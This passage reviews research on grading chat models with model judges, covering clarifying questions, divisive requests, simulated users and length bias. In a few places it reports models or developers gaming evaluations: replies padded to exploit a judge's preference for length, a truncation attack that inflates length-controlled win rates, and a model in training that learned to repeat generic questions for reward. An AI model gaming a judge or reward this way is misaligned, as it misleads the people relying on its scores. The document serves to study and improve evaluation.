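In their view, an ideal judge would declare a tie where people's preferences are likely to diverge. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when people diverged as when they agreed, but it did declare more ties when people mostly saw a tie.

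The HelpSteer2 results are less clear. The judge named a winner less often when people diverged than when they agreed, as Zhang and colleagues would want, but the difference disappears for strong disagreements. The difference may also be due to chance. Each dataset's test portion had 500 pairs, and only about 120 of those from HelpSteer2 would be diverging, so the 57.3% could easily be off by nine points in either direction.

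Naming a winner can be reasonable even when people disagree. If three out of four people prefer a reply, it is the best guess at what the next user will prefer, and a benchmark that averages over hundreds of requests may still rank models as most users would. A judge that favours the same kind of reply every time is a serious problem, because its errors add up across requests instead of cancelling out.

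### How judges grade clarifying questions

Zhang and colleagues looked for such a preference using underspecified requests from CocoNot, a test of when models should not simply comply. They collected replies from Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B that CocoNot's own evaluation had accepted. GPT-4o then identified the replies that answered several readings and those that only asked for clarification. A model judge graded each reply separately, giving an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings and 6.94 to those that only asked for clarification.

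A gap of 1.54 points is large enough to affect a leaderboard. If a fifth of a benchmark's requests are underspecified, a model that asks for clarification on all of them would average 0.31 points lower than one that covers several readings, assuming they do equally well on everything else. That is about six points on WildBench's published scale, where one point of the judge's grade is worth 20.

However, the comparison averages over two groups of replies rather than pairing two replies to the same request. Models may have asked questions more often when requests were hard to answer well in any form, or the model that asked most may have written worse replies in general. Either would widen the gap even if the judge were unbiased. The replies also came from 2024 models, and current judges may grade questions differently.

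Still, judges have a plausible reason to mark questions down, since they never see the reply that a question leads to. The same researchers found a similar pattern in refusals on which people's preferences diverged. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to help won 22% of comparisons with other refusals and lost 71%, while those that proposed some solution won 74%. In both cases the judge favoured the reply that gave the user something to use immediately.

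The researchers also looked for the problem in WildBench itself, using a reward model, a model trained to predict how people will rate a reply. Theirs predicted the probability of each grade from 1 to 5. They calculated a reply's divisiveness by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. A reply with a 30% chance of a 1 and a 40% chance of a 5 scores 0.12, while one that everybody would grade 3 scores zero. They then ranked WildBench's prompts by the average divisiveness of replies from five leading models.

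They then read the 50 most divisive prompts, about 5% of the benchmark. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred the reply that complied. Eight of the 50 prompts were underspecified. At least one model asked for clarification in six of these, and the reply that asked lost in five of the six.

Six cases are weak evidence. If the judge had no preference and each case were a coin toss, the clarifying reply would still lose at least five of the six about 11% of the time. The result is compatible with a true loss rate anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. If the clarifying reply had to beat all four other models' replies to count as winning, it would lose 80% of the time by chance, which is almost exactly the observed rate. The prompts also came from the top of a ranking by divisiveness, so they can't represent underspecified requests in general.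 The CocoNot averages are better evidence of a bias against questions.

### Whether to remove divisive requests

From these results, Zhang and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks with a model judge should use only requests on which people largely agree. Their argument has five premises:

1. People disagree about the better reply to some requests for good reasons, such as reading the request differently.
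2. A model judge usually names a winner on such requests anyway, and tends to favour one kind of reply.
3. A model that follows an equally good policy, such as asking when a request is unclear, therefore loses points.
4. A measure of general capability shouldn't depend on a choice between equally good policies.
5. Reward models can find the divisive requests, so that benchmark makers can inspect and remove them.

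There is strong evidence for reasonable disagreement and fair evidence that judges lean one way, although the evidence for a lean comes mainly from the CocoNot averages and from refusals.

The claim that the policies are equally good is harder to accept as a general rule. Asking which Giants the user means is sensible, but the question about Rochester is a mistake under OpenAI's guidelines. A judge would be right to mark down some clarifying questions, so a low average score for all such questions doesn't show how much of the penalty is unfair. To find out, someone would have to separate the necessary questions from the needless ones and check whether the judge graded them differently.

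The tool for finding divisive requests is also weak. In Zhang and colleagues' test on HelpSteer2, it ranked a strongly diverging pair above a pair that did not strongly diverge about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is better than ordinary reward models, which did slightly worse than guessing, but a benchmark maker who relied on the tool would still delete many harmless requests and keep many divisive ones. Only eight of the 50 WildBench prompts it ranked highest were underspecified in the researchers' sense. Benchmark makers therefore need to look at the prompts before removing them, as the researchers suggest.

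Underspecified requests are common, and a benchmark that filters them out, even perfectly, can't show how models handle them. If one version of a model asked which Giants the user meant and another confidently listed the San Francisco team, both would score the same on the reduced benchmark. The developer would have no reason to choose the version that asks, and with the other version, users who follow American football would get the wrong roster.

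The dispute is partly about what the score is for. Removing divisive requests should make the score more reliable, meaning that another judge or group of people would be more likely to produce the same result. But it also makes the score less valid as a measure of how well a model serves its users, who will keep sending such requests. Removal makes sense if a benchmark's makers only want to compare coding or reasoning on clear tasks and describe the score that way. Most open chat benchmarks are presented as measuring something broader, so it would be better to move their divisive requests into a separate set, with its own score and judge instructions, than to delete them.

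### When more than one verdict is correct

A separate set would still need a way to grade replies when no single verdict is right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) offers one. It calls an item indeterminate if more than one rating can be correct. This differs from disagreement between people, because one careful person may accept several ratings. For instance, whether a comment is toxic may depend on context the rater doesn't have, or on how broadly the instructions define "toxic". The rater could then reasonably answer yes or no.

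Most rating tasks use forced choice, where each rater must pick a single option. Suppose 100 people rate whether a reply is helpful. Forty accept only "yes", 30 accept only "no", and 30 would accept either. If the last 30 split evenly, the count is 55 to 45. The count would be the same if 55 people accepted only "yes" and 45 accepted only "no", with nobody willing to accept both.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal what raters would accept unless the task has a separate option for every combination of acceptable ratings. In a yes-or-no task, a "maybe" option would be enough if the instructions told raters to use it whenever both answers were reasonable.

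Where that isn't practical, they recommend asking raters to mark every rating they consider acceptable. They call these ratings a response set. In the example, 70 of the 100 people accept "yes" and 60 accept "no", so the shares are 0.7 and 0.6. Running a model judge several times on the same item gives two shares for the judge. Its error is the sum of the squared differences between its shares and the raters' shares. A judge with shares of 0.6 and 0.6 has an error of (0.7 − 0.6)² + (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The best judge has the lowest average error over all items.

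Forcing a choice between ratings can change which judge looks best, because people and models may resolve borderline cases differently. A judge could accept exactly the same ratings as people do but choose "no" whenever it has to pick one, so it would appear to disagree with people who tend to choose "yes". Another judge could have quite different standards and match people's forced choices by luck.

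The published study compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. In the worst case, the judge ranked first under forced choice performed 31% worse than the judge ranked first with response sets. In an earlier version with eight judges, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on toxicity under forced choice and Mistral Small came seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse at matching people's decisions about which texts to allow.

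These losses depend on an assumption about how often people would accept more than one rating. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets. They assumed a probability that someone who gave a negative rating, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one, and they varied it across the range they had measured in the judge models. For the fluency of summaries, that range was 0.1 to 0.53. The best forced-choice method lost little until the probability reached about 0.2 or 0.3, so forced choice may do little harm if people rarely see two ratings as equally reasonable. Collecting both kinds of rating for a sample of items would show whether this is true for a given task. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete data.

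Judges could also mark all acceptable verdicts in side-by-side comparisons, where the options are win, tie and lose. A tie between two equally good replies differs from a case where each reply would be better for some users. For the Valentine's card, a judge might accept a win for the draft, because it suits someone in a hurry, and a win for the question, because it suits someone who wants a personal card. The benchmark could then report how often the verdict depends on the user, but not whether the question led to a better card.

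## Supplying the missing context, in advance or through questions

Many of these verdicts would be clear if the judge knew more about the user. Benchmark makers can invent facts about the user and attach them to the request, so that the judge knows what this user wants. Or they can hide the facts from the tested model and see whether it asks for them.

### Attaching invented context

Malaviya and colleagues developed the first approach, which they call contextualized evaluation. They began with the 1,881 requests that three models had agreed needed context. For each request, the same models each wrote a list of up to ten follow-up questions, with a set of plausible answers to each. The researchers picked one model's list at random and kept only the questions that all three models voted important.

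For the five-day itinerary in Switzerland, the published questions include these:

- What is the budget? (economy, mid-range or luxury)
- Which activities appeal most? (outdoor activities, cultural experiences, historical sites or relaxation)
- Who is travelling? (one person, a couple, a family or a group of friends)

The possible answers to these three questions alone describe 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 different trips. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question, keeping the answers consistent with each other. If it chose a family on an economy budget who like the outdoors, a judge with this context has a reason to prefer a plan of lakeside walks and picnics to one built around a spa hotel.

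The jury seems to have been lenient, since requests ended up with an average of 9.32 questions out of ten. When 251 people checked the questions for 154 of the requests, they rated only about 76% of the questions important. They rated about 90% of the answer sets realistic and about 75% complete.

Malaviya and colleagues compared three settings:

1. **Context for nobody.** The models write from the bare request, and the judge sees only that request. Ordinary benchmarks work this way.
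2. **Context for the judge only.** The models still write from the bare request, but the judge also sees the questions and answers.
3. **Context for writer and judge.** Both models receive the context before they write, and the judge grades with the same context.

They tested three pairs of models that ranked next to each other on Chatbot Arena in 2024. Five model judges compared the replies of each pair, and no model judged its own replies. People also compared each pair's replies to 100 requests in each setting, with three people per request.

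### What context changed

The table shows the first model's lead in each pair, which is its share of wins minus the other model's share, in percentage points.

| Pair | Judges | Nobody has context | Judge only | Writer and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs Gemini 1.5 Flash | people | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| | models | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs Llama 3.1 405B | people | +21 | +9 | +31 |
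| | models | 0 | −10 | +51 |
| Gemma 2 27B vs Jamba 1.5 Large | people | −15 | −13 | +15 |
| | models | +16 | −6 | +28 |

Without context, the model judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%, but they preferred GPT-4o by 68% to 32% when both the writers and the judges had context. The setting in which only the judges have context helps to explain this reversal. The models still write without information about the user, so any change from the no-context verdicts should come from the judging.

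People's verdicts on GPT-4o and Gemini hardly changed when only the judges had the context. They reversed only when the models also had the context and wrote new replies. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o was better at adapting its reply to facts about the user, which a model can't do when it sees only the request. For the model judges, about 22 points of the 50-point swing came from judging with context, and the rest came from the new replies.

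So the reversal doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong. Gemini may have written better replies for an unknown user, and GPT-4o for a known one. The human figures are rough, because each is based on only 80 to 93 requests with a clear majority, and a lead could easily be off by 20 points. But the first model in every pair gained when the models writing the replies received the context, and this happened with both kinds of judge, so chance is a less likely explanation.

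Context also made judges agree more often. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of judges who chose the most popular verdict, so two out of three judges choosing the same verdict counts as 67%. Agreement rose by 3 to 11 percentage points among model judges, and every increase was statistically significant. It rose by 3 to 9 points among human judges, but only one of the six increases was significant.

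Without context, agreement was very low, at 66% to 71% among people and 64% to 73% among model judges. Three people choosing between two replies by coin toss would reach 75% on this measure, and five judges doing the same would reach 69%, although allowing ties lowers both figures somewhat, so much of the observed agreement could have been luck.

When model judges agreed more with each other, they did not always agree more with people. Without any context, people and model judges favoured the same model in two of the three pairs, one of them only narrowly. They did so in one pair when only the judges had context, and in all three when the writers had it too. Giving context only to the judges therefore made the model judges more reliable, but there is no clear evidence that it made their verdicts more valid.

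### Were the judges just ticking boxes?

Judges with context also gave fewer reasons based on style, length or tone and more based on relevance, correctness and completeness. The share of surface-level reasons fell by 5 to 7 points, according to GPT-4o's classification of the judges' explanations. The instructions may account for some of this apparent improvement. Model judges had to check each answer in the context first, then choose the reply that incorporated more of them. Human judges also had to mark whether each reply satisfied each answer before giving an overall preference.

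The experiment therefore changed both what judges knew and how they were told to judge. A fourth setting, with the context but no instruction to check each answer, would have separated the two effects.

The ties suggest that the model judges did count satisfied answers. They declared ties in 6% to 8% of comparisons without context, but in less than 1% with it. People declared more ties when the writers had the context as well as the judges, up to 20% for Claude and Llama. A judge that counts may prefer a reply that fits nine preferences to one that fits eight, but a person planning a holiday might be equally happy with both.

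Another weakness is that no user supplied the contexts. Models wrote and filtered the questions and chose the answers, and GPT-4o chose them even for the comparison in which it competed. A request with nine added preferences also resembles a long list of instructions, so the third setting partly tests how well a model follows such lists. All of the models date from 2024, and newer ones may adapt better or differ less from one another.

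Giving context only to the judge can also show which users a model's default replies suit. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate GPT-4o's default replies for different kinds of user. The replies seemed to best suit Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53), but only weakly for income (0.28), so the finding about income needs more evidence.

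### Hiding the context

Attaching context to a request tests whether a model can use facts about a user, but not whether it would have asked for them. To test that, researchers remove some details from a complete request and give the model the incomplete version. Another language model plays a user who knows the missing details and reveals any that the tested model asks about. The tested model has to guess the rest, and its final answer is graded against the complete request.

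Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built AskBench this way from four tests with answer keys in mathematics, medicine, general reasoning and graduate-level science. One complete question is about the most likely diagnosis, based on a heart trace, for a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain. The incomplete version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain. A list of checkpoints covers the missing details, such as the patient's age and medical history.

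AskBench has 400 questions with missing information and another 400 that contain a confident false claim, which the model should correct. The model has three turns and must answer by the last one. A judge model, Qwen3-30B, plays the user, decides whether each message is a question or an answer, and grades the answers. AskBench reports accuracy and coverage, the share of conversations in which the model resolved every checkpoint before answering.

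On the questions with missing information, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 57% accuracy and GPT-4.1 had 50%, and both had only 12% coverage. On the complete source tests, Gemini averaged about 93% and GPT-4.1 about 82%, so the missing details mattered.

But the deleted details didn't always matter. Gemini's accuracy exceeded its coverage by 44 percentage points, so it must have answered at least 44% of the questions correctly without obtaining everything on the list. Some source questions are multiple choice, which makes lucky guesses possible, and some of the deleted details weren't needed. Zhao and colleagues found such cases when they checked 50 of the questions. Low coverage is therefore not always a fault. For example, a doctor may not need every detail in a case description to recognise a heart attack.

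Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards for asking about the missing points. Its accuracy on AskBench's incomplete questions rose from 33% to 62%, and its coverage from 21% to 68%. The training also raised its average accuracy on the complete tests from about 56% to 74%, so some of the gain came from better answering rather than better questions.

Training a model to ask questions can also make it ask too many. On a separate set of tasks for AI agents, the trained model asked questions on 94% of the vague tasks, up from 65%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear tasks directly, down from 100%. A test with only vague tasks would not have shown this drop. The published percentages fit a set of just 17 vague and eight clear tasks, so they are very rough.

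### Putting a price on questions

Accuracy alone doesn't penalise a model for asking five questions where one would do. *RegretBench*, from Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, subtracts the cost of the conversation from its result:

reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model identifies what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't. Penalties apply to unhelpful questions, among other things. Regret is then the difference between the reward of a reference strategy and the model's own:

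regret = reference reward − model's reward

One of the benchmark's questions is "Who are the main actors in the film Red Dust?", and several films have that title. Suppose there are three, all equally likely, and each question to the user costs 0.1. With no other penalties, three strategies compare like this:

| Strategy | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 0.57 |
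| Ask for the year, then answer correctly | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 | 0 |
| Ask three questions, then answer correctly | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 | 0.20 |

Accuracy would rate the last two strategies equally. At a price above 0.67 per question, guessing would be the best of the three.

The actual benchmark deducts from the reward for every token the model writes, instead of deducting a fixed amount per question. On factual questions with a cooperative simulated user, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both identified the right meaning about 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 asked 1.2 questions on average and received a reward of 0.66, while Llama asked 2.1 and received 0.44. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often, at 84%, but its conversations were longer, so its reward was also 0.66.

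The results for K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, show how much the reward depends on the penalties for asking questions and writing long messages. The model succeeded 74% of the time, yet its reward was −4.24. It asked about 3.4 times as many questions as GPT-4.1, but its total penalty was 40 times as large, so the length of its messages must account for most of the difference. A long message is a burden if the user has to read it all, but less so if most of it is reasoning that the user can skip.

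Regret also adds less information here than its definition suggests. For most models in the published results, reward and regret sum to almost exactly 1, so the reference strategy loses almost no reward for its questions, and regret is roughly 1 minus the reward. Ta and colleagues rightly describe regret as relative to the benchmark, because no real assistant can ask a question without writing some words.

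The choice of requests also limits the results. Ta and colleagues kept only questions whose ambiguity a reader could spot from the wording, such as "What did Bernoulli discover?", which could refer to several scientists in the same family. This is fair to the models, but it leaves out requests that only look complete. Rankings also changed with the subject. Grok 4.1 Fast earned more than Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on factual questions, but much less than either when helping users choose a product.

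### How rarely models ask

A model that answers an ambiguous question may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these cases with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. In one test, ten models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, had to answer each question. In another, they had to say whether each question was ambiguous.

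GPT-4.1 labelled 75.5% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only 0.3% of them. The figures for GPT-4o were 80.3% and 0.5%. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't act on it unless asked.

The evidence that these models recognize ambiguity is weaker than those percentages suggest, because GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the clear questions ambiguous, and GPT-4o 62%. A model that flagged every question would score 100% on the ambiguous ones even if it couldn't tell them from clear ones. A better measure is the difference between the two rates, which was 24 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 18 for GPT-4o. Some apparent false alarms may have been correct, since AmbigQA's labels are unreliable, but these models were far from dependable at detecting ambiguity.

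Models also did not always ask more often when a question was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification more often than any other model, did so slightly more on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones (4.9%). The instructions told models to answer directly, which would discourage clarifying questions. The classification also counted a reply that covered several readings as an ordinary answer, so a model could show the user the ambiguity and get no credit for it.

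Newer models don't ask clarifying questions much more often. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) created VagueBench by writing two vaguer versions of each of 250 complete requests to a commercial assistant. One request is to summarise an article in five bullet points, with a focus on its economic implications. The first vague version replaces "summarize" with "work on" but keeps the other details. The second is only "Help me work on this article".

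| Model | Asked when the goal was vague | Asked when goal and details were vague |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

VagueBench treats a clarifying question as the right response to every vague version, which is too strict. Most people asked to work on an article in five bullet points would guess that the user wanted a summary, and Anthropic's instructions to Claude favour attempting the task in such cases. The second version gives much less information, so the low rates of asking there are stronger evidence that models ask too rarely.

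Telling a model to ask more questions works poorly. With such a prompt, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions on 38% and 47% of requests in the two vague versions, up from about 2%. But it also asked on 43% of the complete requests, so it barely distinguished requests that needed a question from those that didn't. After training on simulated conversations, the same model asked on about 90% of vague requests and only 5% of complete ones. A model can therefore learn when to ask, at least for requests like those in training.

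VagueBench says little about writing, however. Only 4.4% of the 4,930 requests in the full collection asked the assistant to create something.

### When the missing facts arrive anyway

Users often add details over several messages without waiting for a question. Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied how models handle this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces they call shards. For example, a maths problem begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

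Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including coding, database queries, maths and summaries. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per message, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. Each conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal.

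Every model did worse on every task when the information arrived in pieces. The paper describes this both as a fall from 90% to 65% and as an average relative loss of 39%. Only the 39% figure matches its published scores, averaged across models and tasks. GPT-4.1's score, for instance, fell from 97% to 73% on coding and from 93% to 46% on database queries.

Performance fell mainly because the models received the pieces over several messages. When they received all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95% of their original performance. Over several messages, they tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to their first attempts.

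In another test that supports this explanation, the simulated user ended some conversations by repeating all the information in a single message. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59% to 77%, still below the 91% it scored when the conversation began with the same list. The final message contained everything the model needed, so something earlier in the conversation must have lowered its score.

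Results also became less predictable. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and defined unreliability as the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores on the same instruction. When information arrived in pieces, this gap averaged roughly 50 points; for example, a model might score about 95 in its best runs and 45 in its worst. The 90th percentile score fell by only 16% compared with complete instructions, so models could often still solve the task, but unreliability more than doubled.

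These results describe models from 2025 and earlier, and training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes that most of the loss can be removed by teaching a model to behave in a long conversation as it does when it has the full request. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) cites other work that reduced the loss through training or by changing how the model handles the conversation's history. Laban and Hayashi left out creative writing because it is difficult to grade, so the loss may not be the same for a long essay.

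### Adapting and asking are different skills

Suppose a model writes excellent family itineraries when it knows about the children, but never asks whether there are any. It would do well in a contextualized evaluation and badly on a test that hides this information. Another model might ask the right questions, then recommend a hotel that doesn't accept children. A benchmark that reports one number for the whole conversation can give both models the same low score.

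| Design | How the model gets the missing facts | What a low score may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Context for writer and judge | all at once, before writing | poor adaptation |
| Instruction split into pieces | over several messages, without asking | early guesses, or poor use of later facts |
| Hidden information | only by asking | too few questions, poor questions or poor adaptation |

In Laban and Hayashi's study, the simulated user reveals another piece of information even if the model never asks for one or says anything useful. A well-chosen question may influence which piece comes next, but the conversations don't test whether a model asks for what it needs.

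Researchers could measure adapting to context and asking useful questions separately by giving a model the same requests in three forms: complete, incomplete with no chance to ask, and incomplete with a user to question. The score on complete requests measures how well the model adapts, and the share of lost points it recovers by asking measures how much its questions help. For example, a model that scores 90, 50 and 60 loses 40 points when information is missing and recovers a quarter of them by asking. A model that scores 70, 50 and 60 loses 20 points and recovers half of them, although both models score 60 when they can ask. For open-ended writing, a judge could grade all three replies against the complete request.

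### How the simulated user affects the score

The result of a hidden-information test depends on how much the simulated user reveals. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask questions, the simulated user responds to any question with all the missing text. If the tested model replied to the Swiss request with "Is there anything else I should know?", this user would supply the budget, the activities and the children at once, and the generic question would earn full marks. The instructions to the model also warn that the task may be missing critical information, which makes it much easier to decide to ask.

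The simulated user in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) follows stricter rules. It answers only the one point the model asks about, in fewer than 20 words. It responds to a vague question by asking what specifically the model needs, so such a question would uncover nothing.

The difference matters even more in training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a cooperative user answered generic questions by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The model in training soon learned to repeat such questions, which earned high rewards but didn't work in more complex situations. The researchers then switched to a stricter user.

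Test designers also have to decide what happens when the model asks a sensible question that the hidden request doesn't answer. If the model asks about food allergies and the full Swiss request doesn't mention any, a real traveller would just answer. The simulated user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) would call the question irrelevant. The one in *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test on scientific computing tasks, would tell the model to make a reasonable assumption. With either reply, the model gets no credit for thinking of something the test designers left out.

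One safeguard is to restrict what the user can say. *MIRA-Math* (2026) tests whether models request missing facts in maths problems. The user can only give one of a fixed set of hints or decline, and the system logs each decision, so researchers can check why a question failed. But a language model still decides whether the question matches a hint, and the method suits maths better than matters of personal taste.

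AskBench carries a further risk because the same model plays the user and grades the conversation. If it misread a question about the patient's age as one about their whole medical history, it could reveal both and then credit the tested model with obtaining both. When Zhao and colleagues had other models re-grade 50 conversations, agreement was at least 96% on whether the final answer was correct, but 60% to 80% on which checkpoints a question had covered. The checkpoint judgements matter most for measuring how well a model asks questions.

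Real users may also be vague, change their minds or refuse to answer. Ta and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick with three kinds of simulated user. With cooperative users, the models earned almost identical rewards (0.566 and 0.565), so a benchmark with only such users would have rated them as equally good. With vague users, Qwen fell to 0.433 and Llama only to 0.529, and a similar gap appeared with users who contradicted themselves.

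## Length as a bias and length as an instruction

Users often don't say how long a reply should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a study from Meta and New York University, found that only three of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions state a length limit. For the rest, the judge has to decide whether a longer reply is better, which depends on why it is longer.

Length can bias the judge. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a model may add three unwanted paragraphs about Canberra, and the judge may mistake them for thoroughness. Extra length can also make a reply more useful, as when a Swiss itinerary includes train times. Some prompts explicitly require length, such as WildBench's request for a G20 essay of more than 1,200 words.

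Length bias is a judge's tendency to prefer longer replies for their length rather than their content. A high win rate for long replies doesn't prove that a judge has this bias, because long replies often contain more of what the user needs.

### Correcting a win rate for length

Dubois and colleagues measured how much AlpacaEval scores change when only the prompt changes. They told GPT-4 Turbo either to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. Against the model's standard replies, the concise replies had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%. Standard replies would score 50% against themselves, so a developer could gain 14 points by adding one sentence to the prompt.

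Their remedy, length-controlled AlpacaEval, estimates what the win rate would have been if both replies had been equally long. It starts with a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a sum of terms:

win probability = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers approach 100%.

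The model term, θₘ − θ_b, is the difference in general strength between the tested model m and the baseline b. The instruction term is (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ, where γₓ measures how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and ψₘ and ψ_b measure how much each model's results depend on that difficulty. This term accounts for cases such as a baseline that is much better at coding than at other tasks.

The length term is

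φ × tanh(d / s)

where d is the length of the tested reply minus that of the baseline's reply, and s is the standard deviation of these differences, roughly their typical size. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth. The coefficient φ measures how strongly a model's wins go together with longer replies.

Suppose the model term is 0.3, φ is 0.8, the reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and there is no instruction term. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.61. The sum is 0.91, and the predicted win probability is 0.71. At three standard deviations, it would be only 0.75.

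To correct the score, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero, which removes the length term. In the example, only the model term of 0.3 remains, so the probability falls from 0.71 to 0.57. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these corrected probabilities over all instructions. The baseline still scores exactly 50% against itself, because every term is zero.

The difficulty of each instruction is estimated from all models together, and the other terms are then fitted separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores already on it.

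The table shows win rates for five models, with the concise prompt first and the verbose prompt second.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

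For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the two prompts shrinks from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappears. The correction helps the other three models much less. The gap for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 only falls from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grows slightly. Dubois and colleagues report a bigger improvement, from 25% to 10%, because they measure variation relative to each model's average score, which rises after the correction. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful.

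The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose replies averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A version of Mistral trained on preference data, whose replies averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Many of the models that lost the most were open models trained in similar ways. This fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long replies, perhaps unintentionally.

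### Gaming the correction

The regression estimates φ by comparing a model's results on different instructions. If the model wins more often where its reply is longer than the baseline's, φ is positive. But a model may write more about subjects it handles well. It would then win on those subjects because its content is better, and the regression would attribute some of these wins to length.

Someone can game length-controlled win rates by deliberately shortening bad replies. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's replies, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and of similar length, and cut the rest to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as it should be for a model that mostly returns fragments. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well if it wrote more.

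Regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ, limited the damage. It makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's weakness first, and to length only for what is left over. This reduced the cheat's score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The penalty is weak enough to have almost no effect on honest models.

The length-balanced win rate is a simpler correction than the regression. It averages two win rates, one for the instructions where the model's reply is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. The truncation attack raised this score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression-based score. This is probably because a few good, slightly longer replies can make up one whole group and so count for half the score.

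The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. It resisted the attack better than the regression did, gaining only 3.6 points, but varied more between concise and verbose prompts. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly because its result can still be read as a win rate. The regression's corrected ranking also agreed slightly better with Chatbot Arena's.

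*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* shows that changing a model's word limit can still change its length-controlled win rate. A small Llama 3 model scored between 23% and 29% depending on the limit it was given. At the best length, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a stronger commercial model. The researchers treat this as evidence that the metric can be gamed. That is a fair warning to leaderboard readers, but the shortest replies had to fit into a tenth of the usual space and some were probably worse, so the range may partly reflect real differences in quality.

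### WildBench's margin

In WildBench, Lin and colleagues apply a simpler rule to individual verdicts. If the winning reply is only slightly better and more than K characters longer than the other, they count the win as a tie.

If K is 500 and a reply of 2,900 characters slightly beats one of 2,300, the winner's reward drops from +0.5 to 0 because the 600-character difference exceeds K. If the judge had called the longer reply much better, it would have kept its full +1. A slight win by the shorter reply always counts. Visitors to the leaderboard can choose K, and setting it to infinity turns the rule off, as in the published reward of 35.7 for GPT-4o.

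This rule needs no fitting, and anyone can check its effect on a single task. It also leaves clear wins alone, so a long reply with much better content keeps its reward. But the margin is the same for every task. Suppose one model writes 1,250 words for the G20 essay and slightly beats another that writes 1,130. The extra 120 words are roughly 700 characters, so the rule turns the win into a tie, even though only the longer essay meets the minimum length. Yet 450 characters of padding in a short factual answer would not be penalized.

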